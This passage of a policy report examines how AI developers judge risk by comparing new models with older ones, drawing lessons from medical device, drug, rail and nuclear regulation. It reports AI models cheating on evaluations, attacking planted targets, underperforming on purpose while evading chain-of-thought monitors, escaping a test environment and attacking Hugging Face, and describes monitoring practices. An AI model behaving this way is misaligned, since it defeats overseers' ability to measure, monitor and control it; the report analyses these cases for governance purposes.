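Alternatively, researchers could link trials. They might compare new models with those of mid-2025 in a later trial, then multiply the result by the one from Hong and colleagues. If both trials found the same ratio with the same uncertainty, the new models would make success about twice as likely as the internet alone, with an interval from roughly 0.8 to 4.7 times. This keeps the baseline free of AI, but each added trial makes the estimate less precise.

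### When old and new models get the same score

Developers can run a benchmark in hours, and they would mostly use benchmarks to compare one release with the next. A benchmark is saturated when models score close to the maximum, which leaves little room to show improvement. Suppose a test has 100 questions, five of them with faulty answer keys, so a model that answered every question correctly would score 95. The old model scores 94 and the new one 95, but on a harder test they would score 20 and 60. A developer that ran only the first test could truthfully report no meaningful increase.

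A fixed threshold would still work on the same test. If the developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model scoring above 80, both models would need them. The high scores are good evidence that the new model can do everything the test covers, even though they don't reliably show whether it can do more than the old one.

Tests can also be too hard to tell models apart. In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, for example, no model completed the simulated network attacks without hints.

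The SaferAI researchers avoid saturated benchmarks when they build their risk models, which means replacing benchmarks as AI models improve. A new benchmark has no scores for older models until someone tests those models on it. A developer that wants to keep using the models of 2023 as its baseline therefore needs to keep them available, or it will eventually have no baseline scores to compare with.

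### Three readings for one model

Comparisons can go wrong even on tests that are neither too easy nor too hard. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the suite has over 100 tasks and that the longest take people about a day.

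METR caught Sol breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | Compared with the first reading |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | – |
| Left out | 71 hours | About 6 times as long |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | More than 20 times as long |

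Transformer points out that the first reading puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The last puts it far ahead. A developer using Opus 4.6 as its baseline could therefore report either no increase or an enormous one. Leaving the attempts out didn't produce a reliable number either, because it removed the data from several of the longest tasks. R&D World reports that the confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

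A comparison between models is only meaningful if the test measures the same thing in both. The rule for scoring cheating hardly affects the result for a model that rarely cheats, but it determined the result for Sol. Testers therefore could not assume that an error in the method would affect both models equally and cancel out.

METR's evaluation of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, went better, although the result was also imprecise. METR put the model's time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes and judged it a "low-risk incremental improvement" for the dangers of automated AI research and models spreading beyond human control. METR didn't need an exact figure as long as even a model at the top of that range would pose little risk. For the same reason, a rough estimate of cyber damage can be enough to enforce a limit that is still far off.

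### Which quantities anyone can bound today

| Quantity | What evidence can support now |
|---|---|
| Success at a defined task with a given model | An upper bound for the people, tools and prompts tested |
| Increase over a world without modern AI | A wide range for models of mid-2025 in one laboratory workflow |
| Yearly damage from frequent attacks such as ransomware | A rough range, which incident data can correct |
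| Yearly chance of a rare attack that kills many people | Expert judgement; past experience rules out only high rates |
| Chance that an AI system escapes human control | No reliable bound |
| All risks added together | No agreed figure |

Ziosi and colleagues point out that loss of control has no relevant history from which to estimate its frequency. The last row has no figure because different kinds of harm are hard to add together. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a single number can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is.

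The first row is enough to enforce some limits. A developer could promise that, with safeguards on, no more than 20% of novices will succeed at a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, and require the upper end of the estimated success rate to stay below 20%. The developer would still need a rough view of total risk to choose that figure, but it could do this before it had a model waiting for release.

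Comparing a new model with those already released doesn't solve the measurement problem for loss of control. A developer can't show that its new model adds little to the chance of an escape if nobody can estimate that chance with or without the model. The developer can still test whether the model has specific abilities an escape would require, such as copying itself to another computer, and set limits on those.

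Whoever enforces a limit also needs measurements that the developer doesn't control. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which developers chose and paid the assessors, set the scope of the audits and could sometimes block negative findings. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about Sol before publication, though METR still reported that its measurement had failed.

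Agreeing on a scoring rule in advance would not have been enough in that case, because METR already had one and it produced the lowest of the three readings. A limit also needs a rule for what happens when a test gives no usable answer. A cautious regulator could treat the model as over the limit until someone measured it better, which would give the developer a reason to help.

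## What happened in fields that approve new products by comparison with old ones

AI companies have been judging new models against existing ones for only a few years. Regulators of medical devices, drugs, railways and nuclear plants have relied on comparisons for decades, so their records can show whether many small, acceptable changes add up to a large one. This has happened with some medical devices. It seems to be rare in drug trials, and the rail and nuclear rules include protections against it.

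### Devices that resemble older devices

In 1976 Congress divided medical devices into three classes by risk. It intended the riskiest, class III, to go through premarket approval, the only route that requires clinical data. Makers of many other devices can use a route called 510(k), after a section of the law. They must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. According to *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, "substantially equivalent" means at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

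The predicate, the older device to which a new one is compared, may itself have reached the market through a comparison with a still older device. This chain can go back to products sold before 1976, when companies did not have to prove safety. A company can use a recalled device as a predicate unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court ruled against it. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) concludes that a finding of equivalence means only that the FDA considers a device no less safe than its predicate, not that the device is safe.

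Congress let class III devices use the 510(k) route temporarily, and in 1990 it told the FDA to set a schedule for ending the exception. Nineteen types of class III device could still use the route in December 2012. One was the metal-on-metal hip, in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. Surgeons had used such hips decades earlier and largely abandoned them because of wear and loosening.

### From a 28-millimetre ball to a 63-millimetre one

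The manufacturer DePuy's filings with the FDA show how one family of these hips grew.

| FDA clearance | Device | Diameter of the ball | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| October and December 2000 | Pinnacle liners | 28 mm, then 36 mm | DePuy's Ultima liners, for the 28 mm size |
| August 2005 | ASR | 39 to 55 mm | Pinnacle liners, Wright Medical's Transcend hip, Ultima parts |
| December 2006 | More Pinnacle liners | 40 and 44 mm | Earlier Pinnacle liners and the ASR |
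| July 2008 | ASR XL | 57 to 63 mm | The ASR and six other devices |

DePuy had a plausible argument each time, but the largest ball more than doubled in diameter in less than eight years. DePuy called the 28 mm liners nearly identical to the Ultima liners, according to Innolitics' *Pinnacle Metal-on-Metal Acetabular Cup Liners*, a consultancy's copy of the FDA file. DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) cites similarities in design, materials and intended use, and gives no clinical results. By 2008 the company was describing the largest hips as a simple addition of sizes that raised no new safety issues (Innolitics' *DePuy ASR XL Modular Acetabular Cup System*).

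DePuy also used each product to help bring the other to market. In 2005 it used the Pinnacle to support the ASR. A year later it pointed out that its larger Pinnacle liners fell within the ASR's range of sizes, according to Innolitics' *DePuy Pinnacle Metal-on-Metal Acetabular Cup Liners (K062426)*.

Williams and colleagues consider it unusual for an industry to measure risk against competitors' products. DePuy did something similar when it cited Wright Medical's Transcend. The 2005 step may have been smaller than it looks in the table, because the Transcend also came in larger sizes.

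In some patients, the two metal surfaces wore against each other and released tiny particles, which caused pain and inflammation. *Framing the failure of medical implants*, a study of British media coverage, dates the first Australian report of high failure rates for the ASR to 2007, a year before the FDA cleared the XL. Ardaugh and colleagues date the Australian registry's first report on the XL itself to September 2008, two months after clearance.

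In 2010 the registry for England and Wales found that about 13% of patients with the XL had needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the XL in Australia in 2009, citing declining demand, and began a wider recall on 23 August 2010 (FDA, *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*, 2011).

Registry data later showed that metal-on-metal hips with large balls failed early as a class, not only DePuy's design, according to *Systematic review of the introduction, early phase study and evaluation of pyrocarbon*, which mainly concerns finger implants. *Failure rates of stemmed metal-on-metal hip replacements* (Smith and colleagues, 2012) estimated that 3.2% of 60-year-old men with a 28 mm ball would need another operation within five years, compared with 5.1% of those with a 52 mm ball. DePuy had kept increasing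 the size of the ball, which made failure more likely.

A clinical trial with only about 115 patients in each group could have caught the problem, since it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 3% and 13%. But researchers would have had to follow the patients for five years, and DePuy could add sizes much faster by comparing designs.

The XL differed from earlier hips in more than size. Ardaugh and colleagues traced it back through 95 devices over more than five decades. They found that DePuy had justified three features of the hip by comparison with different predicates, according to the summary in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023). A surgeon might have good experience with each feature separately without anyone having tested all three in one patient.

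### How common the problem is

Lefkovich and Rothenberg define predicate creep as change that accumulates through repeated clearances, each for a device slightly different from the last. Their example is the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009. Its clearance traces back through 50 earlier devices in 15 product categories, including an operating table and a balloon syringe. This shows how a company can arrive at a new kind of machine by combining familiar ones, but not that the robot is unsafe.

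Surgeons use surgical mesh to support weakened tissue. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, identified all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. For the 74 with known predicates, the older devices used for comparison, those predicates were on average only four and a half years old. A typical mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Zargar and Carr calculate that 97% of the devices in these family trees descended from six meshes on sale before 1976.

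Three of the ancestors had design or material flaws that harmed patients and led to recalls. They had been on the market for three to five years before the recalls, long enough to become predicates for other devices. Twelve of the 74 new meshes (16%) descended from at least one of the three, and five descended from all three.

Descent from a recalled mesh doesn't prove that a newer mesh has the same flaws. A manufacturer may cite a recalled mesh because the two share an intended use, but change the part that failed. Zargar and Carr acknowledge that inherited flaws are hard to quantify. They could not find clinical evidence in the public files for any of the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants, so outsiders can't easily check whether flaws were passed on.

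Researchers traced the approvals of metal hips and surgical mesh because these products had hurt people. The FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year by comparing them with older ones, and most cause no scandal. The traced cases show that this kind of approval can drift badly for years without anyone noticing, but they don't show that it usually does.

### Repairing the 510(k) route

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the 510(k) process. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the institute's committee concluded that the process was not designed to establish safety and effectiveness and that the FDA could not make it do so. The committee recommended replacing it for moderate-risk devices. It said it was not calling the devices already on the market unsafe.

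The FDA kept clearing devices by comparison with older ones, but made narrower changes. In 2014 it proposed to reclassify mesh for pelvic organ prolapse so that manufacturers would need premarket approval even for products already on sale. In 2016 it required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements. Since 2019, makers of some well-understood devices have been able to show that their devices meet performance criteria set by the FDA, instead of comparing test results with those of a device already on the market, so a slightly worse device reaching the market does not lower the standard for later ones.

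DePuy's metal hips also entered the European market under a "substantial equivalence" provision, according to *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*. Companies often obtained approval for metal hip resurfacing by stressing its similarity to established implants, then advertised it to surgeons and patients as an innovation, as *The need of innovation and of preservation of well-established techniques*, published in May 2026, points out. AI developers have the same temptation to call a model a breakthrough in the launch announcement and a minor update in the risk assessment.

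### Drugs that are "not much worse"

When an effective treatment exists, giving trial patients a placebo is often unethical. Researchers may instead run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is at most slightly less effective than the current one. Such a drug can be worth having if it is cheaper, safer or easier to take.

Before the trial, the researchers choose a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they will accept. Afterwards they calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference in effectiveness between the two drugs. The new drug passes only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

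Approved drugs can become less effective over successive trials, which statisticians call biocreep. Suppose the current drug cures 80% of patients, a placebo cures 40%, and a new drug may be up to 10 percentage points worse than the drug it is compared with. A drug that cures 70% might pass and become the comparison for the next trial. The next drug might cure 60%, and the one after that 50%. The fourth would cure 40%, no more than the placebo.

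A series of drugs, each approved by comparison with the one before, is unlikely to decline to the placebo's cure rate, because each trial must show that the new drug is less than 10 percentage points worse. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough. If each trial has about 340 patients per group, an equally good drug passes about 90% of the time, while a drug that is 10 points worse passes only 2.5% of the time. Four drops of that size would reach the placebo's cure rate, but the chance that all four drugs pass is about one in 2.6 million. A drug that is five points worse passes about a third of the time, but it would take eight in a row to reach the placebo's rate, and the chance that all eight pass is well under one in a thousand.

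Creep would be more likely if companies tested many weak candidates at each step, because one would eventually pass by luck. Larger trials would also make it more likely. With 3,000 patients per group, a drug five points worse would almost always pass, because researchers could measure the loss precisely enough to show that it was smaller than 10 points.

In *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated successive trials under different assumptions about the drugs, the choice of comparison and the statistics. They found that biocreep was rare except when the effect of the comparison drug changed from one trial to the next. For example, an antibiotic that cured most patients in the 1990s may cure far fewer now that bacteria have become resistant, so a new drug that nearly matches it today might be hardly better than a placebo.

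Evidence from actual trials was also reassuring. *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials* (Soonawala et al., 2010) combined the results of 170 published trials and found that the new treatments were on average about as effective as the old ones (relative risk 0.994, 95% interval 0.978 to 1.010). The average could hide some weak drugs, and companies may not have published their worst results. But if researchers were routinely replacing treatments with worse ones, the new treatments should have done worse on average.

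Regulators also base the margin on evidence from outside the chain. The FDA expects researchers to use earlier placebo-controlled trials to estimate the comparison drug's benefit, and to set a margin that preserves a substantial part of it. In 2007 it advised against non-inferiority trials of antibiotics for sinusitis and some other mild infections, because the old trials did not reliably show that the standard antibiotics worked, and a new drug could have matched one of them without being effective.

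### Railways that must be no more dangerous

European railway engineers use a principle called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to be at least as safe as a comparable existing one. "Globally" means that engineers assess the system as a whole, so a new signalling system may be worse at preventing one kind of accident if it makes up for this by preventing others.

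If Rₙ is the risk of the nth system and each is compared with the one before, the rule requires

*Rₙ ≤ Rₙ₋₁, and therefore Rₙ ≤ R₀*

The baseline accident rate can only fall. If it drops from 10 to 8 per billion kilometres, the next system has to match 8. A rule that allows a small increase each time lets the baseline rise instead.

The limit applies to the rate, so total harm can still grow. In the example, a railway that carried twice as much traffic after the improvement would have 16 accidents instead of 10. Engineers also need a comparable system to start from, and one may not exist for a new technology.

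The 510(k) standard is worded almost as strictly as GAMAB, since it requires a new device to be at least as safe as its predicate. If the FDA had been able to verify this at every step, the risk could not have risen. But DePuy showed similarity in design, materials and use. A rule against any increase in risk works only if the comparison measures the harm itself or something that reliably predicts it.

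Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 402/2013, an existing railway system can serve as a reference for a new one only if it has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. An equivalent rule for medical devices would have stopped manufacturers from citing recalled mesh to support new products.

European railways have become much safer over the decades, but this is weak evidence that GAMAB made them safer, because over the same period they also introduced automatic braking and closed or protected many level crossings.

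### Nuclear plants with two limits

Operators of American nuclear plants often ask permission to change their equipment or procedures, for instance to test a pump less frequently. Since 1998, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Regulatory Guide 1.174 has set out a method for judging changes that would raise the risk slightly. The main measure is core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that a reactor's fuel will overheat and be seriously damaged.

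| Increase in core damage frequency | Total core damage frequency | NRC's usual response |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100,000 per year | Any | Does not consider the request |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 per year | Considers it |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 per year | Does not consider it |
| Less than 1 in a million | Any, unless it may be well above 1 in 10,000 | Considers it |

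The guide has a parallel set of limits for a large early release of radioactive material, each ten times stricter. The guide treats its limits as approximate, and plants have to keep several layers of protection and adequate safety margins whatever the figures are.

Suppose a plant starts with a core damage frequency of 5 in 100,000 and makes changes that each add 5 in a million. After ten changes, the total reaches 1 in 10,000. A rule that limited only the size of each change would allow an eleventh, but under the guide the NRC would not normally consider it.

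Very small increases in risk could still add up, since a hundred increases of 1 in a million make 1 in 10,000. The guide therefore calls for plants to track the cumulative effect of their changes. NRC staff consider a plant's history along with its latest request, so they can see whether one large change was submitted in several parts. They also expect the plant to monitor the results afterwards.

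The cap on each change is useful even for a plant far below the ceiling, because without it the plant could use up most of its margin in one poorly understood change. A plant above the ceiling can still make improvements and perhaps very small changes.

No American reactor has suffered core damage since 1998, but this doesn't show that the limits work. If about 100 reactors each had a 1 in 10,000 risk of core damage per year, there would be a roughly 75% chance that none of them would suffer it in 28 years.

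The method depends on accurate risk estimates. In late 2001 NRC staff relied partly on the guide's approach when they let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection by several weeks. In March 2002 workers discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC's risk estimate had been flawed. Both limits were in place, but the calculation had left out the corrosion, so applying them could not reveal it.

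### Why some comparisons drifted

Medical devices drifted even though the rule formally allowed no loss of safety. Drug trials seem mostly to have avoided drift under a rule that allows some loss. How the comparison works therefore matters more than how strictly the rule is worded.

| Field | What the applicant has to show | What keeps the standard from slipping |
|---|---|---|
| Devices cleared by 510(k) | Similarity to a predicate, often without clinical data | Little, before the reforms |
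| Non-inferiority drug trials | Results in patients that rule out a loss beyond the margin | A margin based on the benefit over placebo |
| European rail | At least equal safety overall | No permitted increase, and a reference that would still qualify today |
| US nuclear plants | A small estimated increase | A ceiling on the total, and cumulative tracking |

Drug companies have to show that a new drug is at most slightly worse than the old one, whereas device makers could often rely on there being no obvious reason for concern. AI developers sometimes do what the device makers did. When OpenAI treats a fine-tuned model as needing no extra safeguards because the original stayed below a threshold, it is closer to DePuy adding a size than to a company running a drug trial. A developer would be closer to the drug company if it tested the new model and showed that any increase in uplift was below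 a set margin.

### Where AI is different

AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) lists four features that together distinguish AI: its risks change quickly, often involve an adversary, cover many kinds of harm and affect society as a whole. The article therefore describes nuclear power as a poor source of techniques, because its technology changes slowly. This is a good objection to copying the NRC's calculations, which rest on long experience with pumps, valves and operators, but a weaker one to combining two limits, since a fast-changing industry has more need to track its total risk.

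Adversaries make past results harder to use. Criminals can look for the least protected AI model and share ways around its safeguards, whereas a hip implant does not wear out faster when its owner learns of a weakness in the design. A model's failure rate measured last month may therefore be too low this month, much as an old drug trial can mislead once an infection has become resistant.

Feedback on AI models is also slower relative to the pace of change. The British registry needed several years to count failed hip implants, and the manufacturer introduced only a few versions in that time. An AI company may replace a model several times before anyone has comparable data. Registries of AI incidents could still help with fraud, bad medical advice and other frequent harms.

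A faulty hip implant mainly harms the person who receives it, while a dangerous AI model can harm people who have never used it. DePuy's recall protected everyone who had not yet had the operation, but developers can't recall an open-weight model.

The reassuring evidence from drug trials is especially hard to apply to AI. New drugs turned out better than the old ones about as often as worse, so the errors did not all go in the same direction. AI developers deliberately make each model more capable, and many of the abilities that help a biologist or a programmer also help an attacker. Unless safeguards improve at the same pace, risk will mostly rise from one model to the next, as it did when DePuy kept making the ball in its hip implants larger.

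## What the releases of 2023 to 2026 show

Critics of comparing new models only with earlier ones expect AI risk to rise through steps that each look acceptable, as happened with DePuy's hip implants. Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have released enough models, and published enough about them, that part of this prediction can be checked. Greater capability alone doesn't confirm it, because safeguards may have improved too. A weaker rule doesn't confirm it either, because a company may weaken a rule under pressure from competitors rather than because its latest model resembled the one before. The critics' case would be strongest if risk rose even with safeguards taken into account, and if comparison with earlier models allowed the rise.

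### Capability rose quickly

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tested several Claude models on its simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, from April, finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. With so few runs, the rise from three to six could be due to chance (z is about 1.3).

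OpenAI saw similar progress. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. Some of that score came from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test.

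These results don't show how much the risk rose. The Institute's simulated networks had no active defenders. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations at first, so the model that could finish the attack was harder to obtain than the one that got halfway.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's own findings on cybersecurity moved up a level in the same year.

| Date in 2026 | Model | OpenAI's finding |
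|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, for the first time |
| By June | GPT-5.6 Sol | High |
| 7 August | Astra, before release | Critical not ruled out |
| 1 September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, for the first time |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical |

GPT-5.3-Codex was a model for programmers. According to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*, OpenAI extended its protections for High cyber capability to a general-purpose model in March.

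New evidence of Astra's abilities explains the move to Critical better than any comparison does. When OpenAI's experts had the model attack a hardened browser, it escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user's account full control. The Critical threshold describes abilities of this kind, so Sol's performance could not have kept Astra below it.

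The biology results show the value of a fixed threshold more clearly. The non-profit SecureBio found that Astra scored 65.9% on a test of human pathogen capabilities, while Sol scored 66.5%. On another test, Astra scored 61.6% and Sol 67.6%. A developer that looked only at these two comparisons would have found no added risk, although Astra set new records elsewhere. OpenAI kept Astra at High because, on three of four tests, it passed marks based on the performance of human experts. On virology troubleshooting, for example, the mark was 31% and Astra scored about 56%, or 63% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers.

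OpenAI retired two of its tests for Critical biological capability and added three. A company could use such a change to keep a model below a threshold, but this one did not affect Astra's result. Astra scored 0% on one retired test, where the mark was 30%, and 11% on the other, where the mark was 90%. It also missed the mark on all three new tests.

### Releasing Astra under a rule to halt development

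Since April 2025, OpenAI's rule had been to halt further development at the Critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. It did not announce a complete halt for Astra, and it described what it did instead in three posts.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls for Astra, including isolated testing, restricted network access and monitoring whenever the model acted as an agent. OpenAI paused only the internal work that did not yet meet these controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

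Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, but a significant number of other workloads remained paused. For two weeks, OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding what it does) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

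OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical and its safeguards sufficient.

This sequence fits a narrow reading of the rule, under which OpenAI had to specify the safeguards before continuing but did not have to finish building them. OpenAI announced its new controls in the same post as its first warning, when it had found only that Astra might be Critical. On a more natural reading of "halt further development", OpenAI should have paused all work to improve the model. OpenAI did not mention the halt rule in any of the three posts or explain which reading it followed.

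Comparison with earlier models does little to explain these decisions. OpenAI attributed the two-week pause to the breach of Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. It attributed the later restrictions to both the breach and Astra's abilities. OpenAI also did not invoke its competitor clause when it announced the release. It did have a commercial reason to keep the delay short. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regarded sales of AI for defending against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue.

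The standard for the safeguards is harder to defend than the classification. In April 2025 OpenAI left the Critical standard to be specified later, so it worked out which safeguards Astra needed while the model was awaiting release. Koessler and colleagues recommend setting limits in advance to avoid this situation. The general test for release, whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, gives little guidance. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 framework, ailabwatch objected that the same words would suit any level of dangerous capability.

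### Safer than Sol in some ways, harder to monitor in others

OpenAI used a fixed threshold to decide how dangerous Astra was, but much of its published evidence that Astra was safe enough came from comparisons with Sol.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests in cyber jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack planted targets instead of doing the assigned task | 56% of tests | Never |
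| Caught underperforming on purpose, when told to hide it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
| Followed instructions restricting what it wrote in its reasoning | 48% | 93% |

The comparison in the first row probably overstates Astra's advantage. In the system card, OpenAI explains that attacker models generated the fixed jailbreak prompts while trying to break earlier GPT models, so it expected the earlier GPT models to do worse. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes Astra's result more convincing.

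The requests Astra still failed to refuse are also a better guide to its safety than its improvement over the previous model. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's other protections should stop some of those attempts, but a model can be far safer than its predecessor and still be easy for a persistent attacker to misuse.

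For the second row, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led its agents to attack Hugging Face. It removed the usual cyber safeguards and tested whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure. Astra made no attempt, which is encouraging, but even 100 tests without an attempt would be consistent with a true rate of about 3%. On 9 September OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures did not establish reliability in every setting.

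The last two rows are less favourable to Astra. Both concern the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it answers, which OpenAI monitors for signs of misconduct. In the third row, OpenAI told each model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the chain of thought almost always caught Sol and rarely caught Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried this covertly. The figures in the fourth row come from the UK's AI Security Institute, which did not directly test whether Astra could evade monitoring.

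In its safety overview, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, reasoning that the worst results came mostly when testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra was otherwise less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. Weighing a loss in one area against gains in others can be sensible, and GAMAB allows European railway engineers to do so, but they have to show that the whole system is at least as safe. OpenAI's overview gives no such overall measure, so readers have to trust the company's judgement that the gains outweighed the loss.

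OpenAI relied on similarity more directly in a smaller case from 2025. The GPT-5 system card covered gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that gives gpt-5-thinking more computation by running it in parallel. OpenAI treated the safety results for gpt-5-thinking as strong proxies and did not repeat the tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro. The underlying model was the same, but the extra computation could make it more capable than those results showed. Nothing suggests that skipping the tests caused harm.

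### Anthropic's rating goes from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models between February and August 2026. The rating covers risks such as tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* attributes the change to recent security incidents, including a disclosure that three Anthropic models had carried out cyberattacks during tests.

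New evidence therefore explains the higher rating, but the risk may not have risen by the same amount. "Very low" may have been too optimistic in February because the models were already capable of such attacks, or the risk may have grown since then because newer models were more likely to attempt them. Readers can't tell from two verbal ratings which of these happened, or whether the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold.

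By August Anthropic had also developed two successors to Claude Mythos 5, and its staff used the more capable one heavily for writing software and automating engineering. According to SC Media, Anthropic considered that model a noticeable improvement but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview. The comparison helps in judging the pace of progress, but a smaller improvement still adds to the total gain in capability. Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming less certain how to assess that pace.

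Anthropic kept using its models after the risk rating rose, as version 3 of its policy allowed. Critics can fairly cite this as a case of a developer continuing work after its own estimate of absolute risk went up. But comparison with already released models did not hide a gradual increase in risk here, because Anthropic published the new rating. The company generally justifies continuing in such circumstances by pointing to its competitors' behaviour.

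### Commitments that became weaker

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and makes decisions about risks. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers gave their reasons, quotations from the framework and suggestions for improvement.

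The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers also compared earlier and later versions of frameworks and found that some commitments appeared to have become weaker or less specific without clear justification. Outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable adjustment from a retreat when a company doesn't publish a list of changes and its reasons for them.

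Such changes can be mixed, as in OpenAI's April 2025 revision. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to other measures, such as restrictions on political campaigning. It also stopped fully tracking two dangers it had previously included under "model autonomy": a model's ability to carry out a long attack without human direction, and its ability to copy itself and survive. OpenAI said it did not yet understand these dangers well enough, and made them subjects for research instead.

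Fifteen months later, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face without being directed to. Keeping autonomy as a tracked category might not have prevented this, since OpenAI was still tracking cyber capabilities. As ailabwatch pointed out, the same revision also strengthened the framework's coverage of the risk from misaligned models used inside the company, which the previous version had addressed in one sentence.

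Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. If a company set an explicit limit, it would be obvious when it later relaxed it. A company that has promised only to avoid "severe" risk can change what it means by "severe" without editing the document. Stelling and colleagues also warned, as Williams and colleagues did, that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across all companies.

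Their method has limits. They scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. The criteria came from a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was also one of the researchers. Only the comparison between versions gives evidence of whether standards have fallen, since a framework with a low score could have been vague from the start.

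Even where a commitment did become weaker, the cause may not have been comparison between successive models. In February 2026, after the study, Anthropic retreated from its commitment to pause unilaterally, saying it would be dangerous to stop while competitors continued. The law may also encourage weaker commitments, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives the developer's lawyers a reason to prefer promises that are easy to keep.

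### Protections that became stronger

Companies also added safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, which set stricter security and stricter safeguards against misuse. But a company can adopt a protection without applying it everywhere. Starting at about the same time, classifiers failed to run on contractors' conversations for eleven months.

With Astra, OpenAI restricted the most dangerous abilities rather than withholding the whole model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions at first. OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive work. It would also warn users that false alarms could interrupt even work unrelated to security. Restricting access reduced the danger of misuse at launch, but how much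 protection remains depends on how widely OpenAI extends access and how well it checks applicants.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face. Before then, it had not monitored every training and evaluation run in which models used tools. By August it required this for all such runs with models at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

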